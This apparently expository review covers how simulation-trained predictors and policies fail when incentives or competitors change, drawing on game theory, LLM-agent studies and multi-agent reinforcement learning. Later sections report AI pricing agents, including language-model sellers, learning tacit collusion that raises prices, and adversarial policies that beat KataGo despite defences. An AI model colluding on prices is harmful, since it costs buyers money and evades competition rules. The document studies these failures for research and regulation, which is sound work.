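A developer who knew every payoff could still be unable to predict behaviour, because the same payoffs can support several equilibria. If the couple choosing between two films each get 2 from seeing their own favourite together, 1 from seeing the other film together and 0 from going alone, there are three equilibria. In two of them, they go to the same film. In the third, each picks their own favourite two thirds of the time, and they meet only four ninths of the time. θ alone therefore does not determine D(θ). A forecast also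 needs a rule for which equilibrium people will reach, based for example on local custom or earlier rounds.

If the agents in a simulation always settle on the first film, a model trained on their choices will choose that film every time. It earns 0 with a partner from a group that settled on the second film, even though the partner's preferences are the same as in the simulation. A change in incentives can cause the same failure, because it can disrupt an established pattern and the agents may then settle on a different one.

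Equilibria can also move abruptly. In the dry cleaner example, if a recession costs each operating firm $99,000, NewCleaner still enters and OldCleaner earns $1,000. If it costs $101,000, NewCleaner stays out and OldCleaner earns $199,000. If a model were fitted to recessions costing between zero and $90,000, NewCleaner would enter in every training example, and the data would contain no sign that recessions affect entry.

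### When transfer works

Transfer is most dependable when agents respond smoothly. Suppose a model predicts rivals' bids with an average error of e, the mix of items stays the same, and a change in incentives moves no bid by more than d. The average error afterwards is then at most e + d. If both bidders in the training auction become slightly risk-averse, with r falling from 1 to 0.9, their bids on a $100 item rise from $50 to $52.63, and a model that still predicts $50 is only $2.63 out. (A small error can still be expensive for a policy, since a bid one cent too low loses the item.)

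Small policy changes have the further advantage that the public may take a long time to notice them, and old patterns of behaviour persist in the meantime. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) attributes this argument to Eric Leeper and Tao Zha. The argument is probably weaker for automated bidders, which can detect small changes in price and adjust within hours.

A model can handle larger changes if its training data already cover them. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) notes that models fitted to past patterns can partly overcome the Lucas critique when the data include changes of policy. For the auction, the logs would need to cover sales with two, five and ten bidders and record the number each time, so that the model could learn how bids depend on it. A thousand simulated markets that varied budgets but kept the same payment rule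 would contain no evidence about a new payment rule.

A developer also has limited ways to check in advance that the conditions for transfer hold. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) studies classifiers that first convert their inputs into a smaller set of features, and sets out three requirements for these features. One is that they still allow accurate predictions on the training data, which a developer can test. The other two refer to the new distribution, so testing them requires data from it.

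Sometimes theory can show that a change reaches agents through only one channel. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) discusses Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf's condition that a central bank's policy affects people only through the interest rates they expect. Past surprises in interest rates are then enough to work out the effects of a new rule, at least in a linear model. The method fails if people also react to the rule itself.

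When the primitives are known, a developer can recalculate the equilibrium, as in the auction example, instead of extrapolating from old behaviour. For the forecast to hold, the agents must also understand the change. Lucas thought economists could hope to forecast responses to a well-publicised change of rule, but not to a series of unexplained decisions, because nobody could tell how people would interpret them.

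Some evidence suggests that building in primitives helps even when they are only estimated. Liang reports a comparison of how well economic models and black-box algorithms predict how people value gambles. The algorithms were more accurate than the economic models when the training and test data came from the same study, but less accurate when they came from different studies. The economic models had the advantage specifically when the new data involved different gambles, which required extrapolation. A separate study of cash payments to poor families also found that economic models gave better policy recommendations in new places. Liang cautions that more studies are needed to establish how widely this holds.

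## When preferences and payoffs change

A change in one participant's preferences can change someone else's behaviour. Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails at the same time. Column earns 1 if the choices differ. Row earns x if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. The table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | x, 0 | 0, 1 |
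| Row plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A predictable player would lose, so in equilibrium both players randomise. If Column plays heads with probability q, Row earns xq on average from heads and 1 − q from tails. If one side earned more, Row would always play it, and Column would respond by always playing the opposite. So the two averages must be equal in equilibrium, which gives q = 1/(1 + x). Column's payoffs do not contain x, and the same reasoning applied to them shows that Row plays heads with probability 1/2.

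When x, Row's payoff from matching on heads, is 1, both players choose heads half the time. If Row comes to care more about matching on heads and x rises to 3, Column's share of heads, q, falls to 1/4, while Row's stays at 1/2. An analyst who saw only the two records of play would probably conclude that Column's preferences had changed. Someone who knew the structure of the game could work out Row's new payoff from Column's behaviour, since x = (1 − q)/q.

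A predictor trained when x was 1 is still right about Row, but its forecast of Column is now off by 25 percentage points. A policy that relies on this forecast can do badly. Suppose a model playing as Row is given the new value of x, 3, but still uses the old forecast that Column plays heads half the time. Under that forecast, heads earns 1.5 on average and tails 0.5, so the model always plays heads. Against Column's new mix it earns only 0.75 on average, the same as any other choice would earn, so its regret is zero at first. But once Column notices the pattern and always plays tails, the model earns nothing. Playing tails would then earn 1, so the model's regret is 1.

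### How people respond to new payoffs

Real players don't follow the equilibrium this closely. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a series of games once each, then changed a payoff in a way that should have made no difference in equilibrium. Behaviour often changed a great deal. In the heads-and-tails game, people played close to the equilibrium when the payoffs were symmetric, but when one payoff was much larger than the others, players tended to choose the action that could earn it. So if x rose to 3 among real people, Row would probably play heads more often too. A simulator that computed the equilibrium would miss this change, and one that replayed old behaviour would miss both players' changes.

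Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, got a much better fit by assuming instead that players dislike risk and that they choose better-paying actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Their estimates of risk aversion were similar across games and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices. This supports the idea that a model of the primitives, such as risk preferences, can carry over to new payoffs when a record of behaviour does not.

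### Instructions that fit one game and fail on the next

Language models offer another way to apply a theory to new payoffs, because a developer can describe both the theory and the new game in words. In the March 2026 version of *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton tested this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, looking for prompts that would make its choices match people's in games it had not been fitted to.

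They began with a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to measure how far ahead people think. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The simplest choice is to ask for the guaranteed 20. A player who expects this asks for 19, a player who expects that asks for 18, and so on. Economists call these players level 0, level 1 and level 2, and they call the theory level-k reasoning. Most of the students in the original experiment asked for 17 or 18. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of trials.

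Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts based on the theory, most of which told the model how many steps ahead to think, and found the mixture that best matched the students' choices. For comparison, they did the same with ten prompts that each told the model to always pick a particular number. They then tested both mixtures on two variants of the game. In the "costless" variant, any request below 20 pays a flat 17, so going lower costs nothing extra. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. Students had played these variants quite differently from the original game, where 12% asked for 19, compared with 40% in the costless variant and 47% in the cycle variant.

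The table shows how far each set of simulated choices was from the students' choices, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows when a model gives low probability to things people often do.

| Prompts | Original game (used for fitting) | Costless variant | Cycle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mixture of reasoning levels | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
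| Mixture of "always pick N" | 0 | above 0.93 | above 0.95 |

The "always pick N" mixture matched the original data perfectly but did worse than the uninstructed model after the payoffs changed, because it kept reproducing how often students had chosen each number in the original game. Testing it on held-back choices from that game would not have revealed the problem. Theories unrelated to the task did not help either. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types barely improved on the uninstructed model, even in the original game.

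Manning and Horton next had 955 people play four new games with the numbers 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. The reasoning-level prompts, which were based on a theory of how people play such games and weighted to fit the students, reduced the uninstructed model's error by between 53% and 73%. In two of the four games, they predicted people's choices better than the students' own choices in a nearly identical older game did.

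### A test on 883,320 games

Four new games are a small sample, and researchers could pick ones that suit their method. To avoid this, Manning and Horton defined a population of 883,320 games before collecting any data from it. In each game, two people choose whole numbers between two limits. The games differ in the limits, the points for each number, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Some rules reward players for choosing the same number, while others let only one player win.

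Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game. After exclusions, they analysed 4,249 people and 1,490 games. They compared the probability each method had assigned to the choices people made. A ratio of 1.54 means that the reasoning-level agents typically assigned those choices 54% more probability than the alternative did.

| Reasoning-level agents compared with | Probability ratio |
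|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which is related to level-k theory, each player responds to a mixture of all the less sophisticated players. Many of the games have several equilibria, so Manning and Horton used a standard procedure to select one. They also assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time, except in the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. The agents stayed ahead when Manning and Horton changed this figure to 5%, 10% or 30%.

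In the last row of the table, the agents' advantage over a method that treats every option as equally likely is only 22%. The ratios also imply that this uninformed method beat the uninstructed GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model and the equilibrium. The theory-based agents were the best of the methods tested, but part of their lead reflects how badly the alternatives did. The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model also somewhat favoured the agents, because Manning and Horton had tuned the agents on data from a related game, while that model used a standard value from earlier research.

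Manning and Horton accept that, without a correct causal model, they cannot guarantee accurate predictions in an arbitrary new setting. Random sampling lets them estimate the agents' average advantage across the whole population of games, including those nobody played. That average is not guaranteed to hold for any particular game or for games outside the population. Each game is also played only once, by two people and without feedback, so the results provide little evidence about a market in which participants learn from one another for months.

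They suggest in a footnote that such agents may be less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, because a language model can read about a new policy and reason about its effects. The results partly support this, since the agents adjusted to new payoffs in roughly the right way. But the mixture of reasoning levels came from 108 students in one experiment. If higher stakes made people think further ahead, that mixture would be out of date.

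### Training on one game and playing another

A developer can also train a model on a game directly, instead of describing a theory in a prompt. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (July 2026), Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues measured how well this training carries over to other games. They fine-tuned 49 small language models, none with more than 3 billion parameters, on 15 classic games, using a separate copy of the model for each game. Every training example described the payoffs and gave an action drawn from the game's equilibrium. The descriptions left out the game's name and used random letters for the actions, so a model could not succeed by memorising a label. They then tested each copy on the other 14 games and measured whether training had brought its choices closer to equilibrium.

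The pairing of training game and test game accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the results. The choice of model accounted for only 2.8%, and the remaining 20.1% came from models responding differently to the same pairing. Most of the pairing's effect came from the specific combination of games rather than from some games being good to train on or easy to play, although the estimate of that split is imprecise. Switching from one small model to another is therefore unlikely to make up for training on the wrong incentives.

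For some pairs of games, training on one left the models further from equilibrium in the other than they had been before training. The least useful games to train on were Harmony, the Trust Game and the Bertrand Duopoly, in which two sellers compete on price. The most useful were Chicken, the Entry Game and Pure Coordination.

Part of this ranking may reflect the scoring method. In the three most useful games, the training target was a random mixture of actions, while in the three least useful it was a single action. A model that learns to split its probability evenly is never very far from any target. In a game with two actions and one correct answer, an even split has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 for a confident wrong answer. Training on games with mixed targets could therefore improve a model's scores on other games by making it less confident, without teaching it to respond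 to payoffs.

Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma show how a change in payoffs can reverse which action is right. In both games, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The example payoffs below use the same four numbers for each game.

| What happens | Player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Player's payoff in Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| The player defects and the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
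| The player cooperates and the other defects | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the other player does, while cooperating always earns more in Harmony. A policy that learned in Harmony to always cooperate would earn 0 against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting would earn 1. Caiata and colleagues found no meaningful transfer between the two games in either direction, which they attribute to the games having opposite best actions. But models trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma did well in Deadlock and Compromise, two other games in which defecting is always best.

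The result also shows that the models had not learned a general rule. A model that chose the action with the higher payoff against every possible move would have played both games correctly. Larger models, or models trained on several games at once, might learn such a rule.

This reversal is hard to detect from summary measures of a game. Caiata and colleagues describe each game with two numbers, one for how random the equilibrium is and one for how much the best action depends on the opponent. These numbers predicted transfer to unseen games better than any other description they tested. Yet both are zero for Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither measures which action is best. A developer who relied on them to judge whether old training data suited a new market could miss a reversal of incentives.

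### The generator's own preferences

In these examples, the training data matched one set of incentives, and the predictions went wrong when the incentives changed. When a language model plays the simulated agents, the data may be wrong from the start. A designer can tell the model to maximise its points, but its choices also reflect habits from its own training, such as cooperating or splitting money evenly, and these habits act as preferences in the simulation. If the simulated Row plays as though x were 1 and real users have an x of 3, a predictor trained on the simulation will misjudge Column as soon as it is deployed.

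Language models often behave differently from people in strategic games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies that compare the two. The models usually offered more equal splits and cooperated more often than people did. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, for instance, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. In games where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, the models were closer to equilibrium than people were.

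Teo argues that simulated agents differ from people because language models reproduce textbook solutions, while people systematically depart from them because their ability to calculate is limited. This explanation fits the guessing games better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect and GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were. A designer therefore can't correct for the mismatch by assuming that simulated agents are simply more rational than people.

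The mismatch can also affect how agents respond to a change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed, since there is less reason to build trust with a partner who will soon leave. One model, Qwen, cooperated in every round under both conditions. Another, Phi, shifted in the opposite direction from people, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

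Averaged over both conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people about 42%. A developer who checked only the average would have seen a close match, even though Phi responded to the change in the opposite way to people. The experiment was small, and the models' changing partners had no memory, unlike the human ones, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The sensible precaution is to check how a simulator responds when incentives change, as well as how it behaves on average.

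Letting simulated agents interact for many rounds does not necessarily fix this. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor 0.6. People typically give about half their tokens at first, then less as they see others holding back. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about 8 tokens over the ten rounds. The models' average contributions rose by 1 or 2 tokens, at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

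When told the average contribution of the rest of the group, the largest model adjusted its own about as much as people do. But its contributions did not decline over repeated play the way people's do. Teo concludes that the models choose a level of reasoning that suits the general type of game and keep to it, instead of revising their beliefs as the game goes on. A predictor trained on this data would predict growing cooperation in games where cooperation among people would collapse. Teo tested only one family of models, and notes that larger models in another study did change their behaviour in the final round, so the limitation may not apply to more capable systems.

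More capable models can also differ from people by playing the game better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors with the play of four language models. The people and the models faced the same 15 computer opponents, whose moves followed patterns that an attentive player could exploit. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 found the patterns sooner than people did and won more often.

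To see why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to produce short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program for people tracked how often the opponent used each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move tended to follow which. Programs designed for people predicted the language models less well, and vice versa, even after Wang and colleagues refitted the programs' numerical settings to the new players. Adjusting a few parameters in a simulator may therefore not be enough to make simulated players behave like real people.

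The programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other model's behavior well. If the real participants in a market are language-model agents, data from a similar model may match their behavior reasonably well. The mismatch is a greater concern when the simulated agents stand in for people.

An initial mismatch also makes later failures harder to interpret. Suppose a simulator assumes that x is 3, but x is 1 for real users. If the users' preferences then change and x rises to 3, the predictor becomes more accurate, and the developer might conclude that it copes well with change. To measure the effect of a change in incentives, a developer needs to know how large the error was before the change.

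### How stable human preferences are

Reducing the mismatch requires good measurements of what people want, and those measurements may not stay accurate for long. The best evidence concerns attitudes to risk, which determined how high the bidders in the auction example bid. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people from 33 long-running surveys that repeatedly asked the same people the same questions.

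Reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged an estimated 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. People's answers also became less similar to their earlier ones as the gap between surveys grew. The average correlation between different measures of risk preference was only 0.17.

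These results are a problem for developers who want each simulated agent to represent a particular person. About three quarters of the differences between people in a typical lottery task are noise, so an agent fitted to one person's choices would mostly copy that noise. These results matter less for a simulation that only needs a realistic population. Correlations over time show whether the same people remain the most cautious, and would not change if everyone became more cautious by the same amount. The average can also stay steady while individual answers vary, which may help explain why Goeree and colleagues found similar levels of risk aversion across games, auctions and lotteries.

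## When competitors change

When a new participant joins a market or an existing one installs new software, a policy trained in a simulator faces a competitor it was not trained against. The policy has often interacted with its training partners millions of times, but what it learned from them may not apply to other competitors.

During training, a learner can't easily tell a rival from the rest of the environment. If the rival's policy is fixed, its next move depends only on what it has observed so far, much as an auction's price depends on the bids, so finding a best response is an ordinary single-learner problem. The learner adapts to everything the rival does, including habits unrelated to the payoffs. If the rival is also learning, it adapts in turn, and after long training the two may share conventions that work with nobody else.

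In the game where a couple chooses between two films, such a convention can lower payoffs when partners change. Suppose a developer trains four pairs of agents on this game. Pairs 1 and 2 settle on the first film, and pairs 3 and 4 settle on the second. Two agents earn a total of 3 if they go to the same film and nothing if they go to different ones. The table gives the total payoff when the first agent from one pair plays with the second agent from another.

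| | Second agent from pair 1 | From pair 2 | From pair 3 | From pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent from pair 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From pair 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From pair 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| From pair 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Agents that trained together (the diagonal) always earn 3. The other twelve combinations average 1, so pairing agents that trained separately cuts the average payoff by two thirds. Yet every agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and none is better at the game than the others.

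### Agents that trained apart

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built tables like this for neural-network policies and called them joint policy correlation matrices. They repeated the same training experiment several times, changing only the seed, which determines the computer's random choices. Each run produced one policy for each of two players. They then paired the first player's policy from every run with the second player's policy from every run, had each pair play 100 episodes, and recorded the average combined return. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average on the diagonal (pairs trained in the same run) and O is the average everywhere else.

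The main test was laser tag, in which two agents move around a grid, each seeing only part of it. An agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the target back to a starting position. On the smallest map, policies that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them, while policies from separate runs scored 20.03. The score was 34.2% lower even though the game, learning method and amount of training were the same.

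| Game | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 2.2% | none |

The loss was greater on the larger maps, where an agent sees a smaller share of the grid and has to rely more on guesses about its partner. (The figures for the middle map are uncertain. The average scores printed beside them imply losses of about 61% and 13%.)

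A new competitor causes regret only if the best action depends on what that competitor does. In gathering, the agents collect apples, and in pathfind, both earn a point once each has reached its own destination. Agents paired with strangers did almost as well in these games as agents paired with their training partners, presumably because neither game requires coordination, as Lanctot and colleagues suggest. An agent can walk to an apple whatever the other one does. Likewise, the bidder in the auction example had no regret when its rival became risk-averse.

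To reduce the loss, Lanctot and colleagues changed the training partners. Their method starts with a policy that acts at random and trains a second policy to do well against it. Each later policy trains against a mixture of the earlier ones. Policies that score well get a larger share of the mixture, but every policy keeps some minimum share, so the learner cannot ignore weak or strange opponents. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels of training. On the largest map, three levels cut the loss from 71.7% to 24.6%, five cut it to 15.6%, and ten to 15.0%.

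Training against a mixture can also lower returns. In pathfind, where unfamiliar policies caused little trouble to begin with, the combined score of policies from separate runs fell about 14%, from about 106 under ordinary training to 91 under mixture training.

Lanctot and colleagues found another trade-off in Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to compute exact best responses. Policies trained against mixtures won more from a set of fixed opponents than policies from a method that aims for equilibrium. But the second method ended up closer to equilibrium, so an opponent designed to beat it could have won less. A developer may have to choose between profiting from weak competitors and being safe against strong ones.

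### Punishments that work only between training partners

In pricing, a convention between training partners can be worth a lot of money to sellers, at their customers' expense. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 7 if both charge the competitive price, which is the equilibrium when they meet only once. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 12 that week. If undercutting starts a price war that never ends, the seller earns 7 in every later week. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keeping the high price is then worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 12 + 7δ/(1 − δ). The high price survives if

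δ ≥ (12 − 10)/(12 − 7) = 0.4.

Both sellers have to be at least this patient, and each has to respond to the other's price cuts in a way that makes them unprofitable. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high this way without an agreement. Simple learning programs can learn something similar by trial and error.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) tested whether such behaviour persists outside the simulator. They trained pairs of sellers by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Each seller chose from 20 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. Training stopped once the sellers' choices had been stable for 100,000 rounds, which took more than two million rounds on average.

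The experimenters measured collusion with an index that is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are as high as a single owner of both sellers could make them. By the end of training, the index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

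Eschenbaum and colleagues took one seller from each of two runs that differed only in their seed. They froze both policies and put the sellers in a new market that began from random prices. Collusion disappeared, and profits fell to about the competitive level on average. More rounds of play did not restore them.

The sellers failed because two training runs can reach the same high price but learn different ways of returning to it. Suppose the sellers in one run recover from a price war by charging $1.50, then $1.60, then $1.80, while those in another go through $1.55 and $1.70. When a seller from each run meets the other, one charges $1.50 and the other $1.55. Neither has much experience of that combination, so each responds with whatever estimate early trial and error left in its table. Eschenbaum and colleagues found differences of this sort when they traced where each possible pair of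 prices would lead. Some training pairs returned to the high price from any starting point, while others could get stuck elsewhere. In the two mixed pairs whose paths they show, the sellers could end up in several places, none of which was the high price both had charged in training.

They also paired sellers that had trained against rivals with different costs. They adjusted product quality along with cost so that the competitive and collusive profits were the same in every market. Any drop in profit therefore came from the sellers' behaviour, not from a less profitable market. The collusion index fell by 72% on average. Collusion collapsed most completely when the two sellers' costs were close. When the gap was larger, the seller with lower costs often kept some of its extra profit.

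If the sellers kept learning in the new market, they eventually colluded again, but only after a very large number of rounds. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, the two million rounds of the original training would take 38 years.

Collusion did become robust when Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own last price. This reduced the number of situations a seller could face from 400 to 20, and the number of possible strategies from 20<sup>400</sup> to 20<sup>20</sup>, so sellers trained in separate runs were less likely to learn incompatible strategies. In markets with higher costs, the sellers again learned to charge high prices, and they earned almost the same profits whether or not they were paired with their training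 partner.

But a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to a price cut, so its high price is safe only as long as the rival doesn't discover that undercutting is profitable. That may be why these sellers did worse when they kept learning than when their policies were frozen. The restriction removed their dependence on a particular partner's punishments, apparently by removing most of the punishment.

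Buyers benefit when the original policies fail, because prices fall. Firms that train their pricing programs separately may find it hard to collude by accident, but they could make collusion easier by agreeing on what the programs observe and how they learn. Eschenbaum and colleagues regard such coordination as the main thing for regulators to detect or prevent.

### Sellers that differ from one another

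High prices also depend on sellers being similar when their pricing programs learn in the market itself. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) simulates sellers that see only their own profits and adjust their prices as they go. When the sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly reached the competitive level. Prices stayed high only when a few sellers all used the same algorithm, either Q-learning or UCB. UCB picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate and involves no randomness, so identical copies tend to try the same prices at the same time and get little evidence of what they would earn by undercutting each other.

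*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers run by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In each round, the model received a prompt with its costs, how much to value future profit, and what had happened in up to 100 earlier rounds. The results show which differences between rivals matter, but they don't measure what happens when training data go out of date, because the sellers had no training on simulated markets. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

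| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | $1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |

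The arithmetic of price wars explains the second and third rows. A seller that cares only about current profit has a δ of zero and will always undercut, whatever its rival threatens. Poor data weaken the threat because the rival may miss a price cut. If it notices a cut with probability ρ, the condition for a stable high price in the earlier example becomes δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3ρ). The threshold is 0.4 when the rival notices every cut, as before, and 0.77 when it notices one in five. If the rival never notices, the threshold is 1, which no seller that discounts future profit can meet.

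Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had almost no effect on the final price, although the sellers took 458 rounds to converge, compared with 195 for two identical models. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. So a competitor can make a change as obvious as switching to a weaker model without disrupting the arrangement, but a change in what it can see or how far ahead it plans disrupts it badly.

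The row with the frozen Q-learner comes closest to a test of transfer. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners against each other until their behaviour settled, then froze one and paired it with the language model. They attribute the low prices to the two kinds of algorithm failing to read each other's signals. Eschenbaum and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, since their frozen Q-learners failed just as badly with other Q-learners. Measuring the language model's contribution would also require pairing the frozen seller with a Q-learner from a separate run.

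Adding sellers eventually brought prices down too. The average price was 36% above $1.47 with three patient sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. These percentages understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level, which also falls as sellers join. Under the experiment's demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31, and their actual price of $1.51 was still about 15% higher.

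A check with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, suggests that more capable models may be better at sustaining collusion when sellers differ. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced this markup to 36% and unequal data reduced it to 42%, both proportionally smaller drops than with DeepSeek. Keppo and colleagues ran each of these conditions only five times, and the main ones ten times, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Even so, differences between sellers may not protect buyers from collusion by better models.

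Algorithmic pricing can also raise prices in real markets. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, described in a 2025 review by Bichler and colleagues, found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose by 28% once both had adopted pricing software. Margins did not change where a station had no local competitor. These findings are compatible with the experiments with frozen policies, because petrol stations can keep adjusting to the same neighbour for years, and some may use similar software.

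### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

In the board game Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so the players have no shared convention to maintain. In games like this, an idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy has the best possible worst-case result, and a program that had reached one would do no worse than that against an unfamiliar opponent.

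Actual programs fall short of this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play and was far better than any human. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateur players could beat the adversary.

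The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring before KataGo detects the threat. KataGo still lost 72% of games even when it examined ten million positions per move. Other Go programs share the weakness. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs, and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five others that the attack works against, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

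Self-play can leave such a gap because the training data contain only positions that the program's own choices lead to. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that a network rated as about even (0.004, where −1 is a certain loss) when it was close to lost (−0.82). The usual search method did not visit this position, so it never entered the training games and the error went uncorrected. *Search-contempt* changes the search to steer self-play towards positions the network misjudges. The change is meant to reduce the computation needed for training, and whether it would also protect a Go program from a determined attacker remains open.

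Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none of them held against new attackers.

| Defence | Against attacks it was designed for | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Start some self-play games from attack positions | No losses to the original adversary | Lost 56% of games, examining 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% of games at 512 positions per move |
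| Replace the usual type of neural network with a transformer | Still lost to the original attack | Still vulnerable |

KataGo's developer adopted the first defence at the end of 2022. At first only 0.08% of self-play games began from such positions, and this later rose to a few tenths of a per cent, so a larger share might work better. In the second defence, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. This made the program harder to beat when it had time to look ahead, but a new attacker still beat it with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

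Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. A person who had learned to handle one would find the others no harder, but the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the attack. One quite different attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

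Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against an identical opponent gives a program little incentive to explore. They did not test this directly, but inferred it after results with the transformer ruled out the usual network design. The newest network in their experiments dates from May 2024, so later programs may be more robust.

These win rates describe a worst case. The attackers could query a copy of the program's network without limit and trained only to beat it. A firm entering a market usually cannot run its competitor's bidding software, and it wants to make money against whatever competitors it faces. The Go results show how badly a policy can fail against an opponent outside its training data, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary newcomer would cause such a failure. Developers can look for weak spots before anyone else does.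 *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a policy plays badly, without needing to train an attacker.

### Stronger rivals and unfamiliar ones

A policy may earn less against a new rival because the rival is stronger, which lowers the attainable return. The rival may also be only unfamiliar, in which case the loss is regret, meaning return the policy could have earned but didn't. Falling returns alone can't distinguish the two cases.

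Lanctot and colleagues, and Eschenbaum and colleagues in their test with equal costs, drew the strangers from the same training procedure as the original partners. The strangers were equally good on average, so greater strength can't explain the lost return. But neither study computes the best response to each stranger, so some of that return may have been impossible to earn. For example, a frozen seller with its own way of ending price wars might never settle at a high price, whatever the other seller did.

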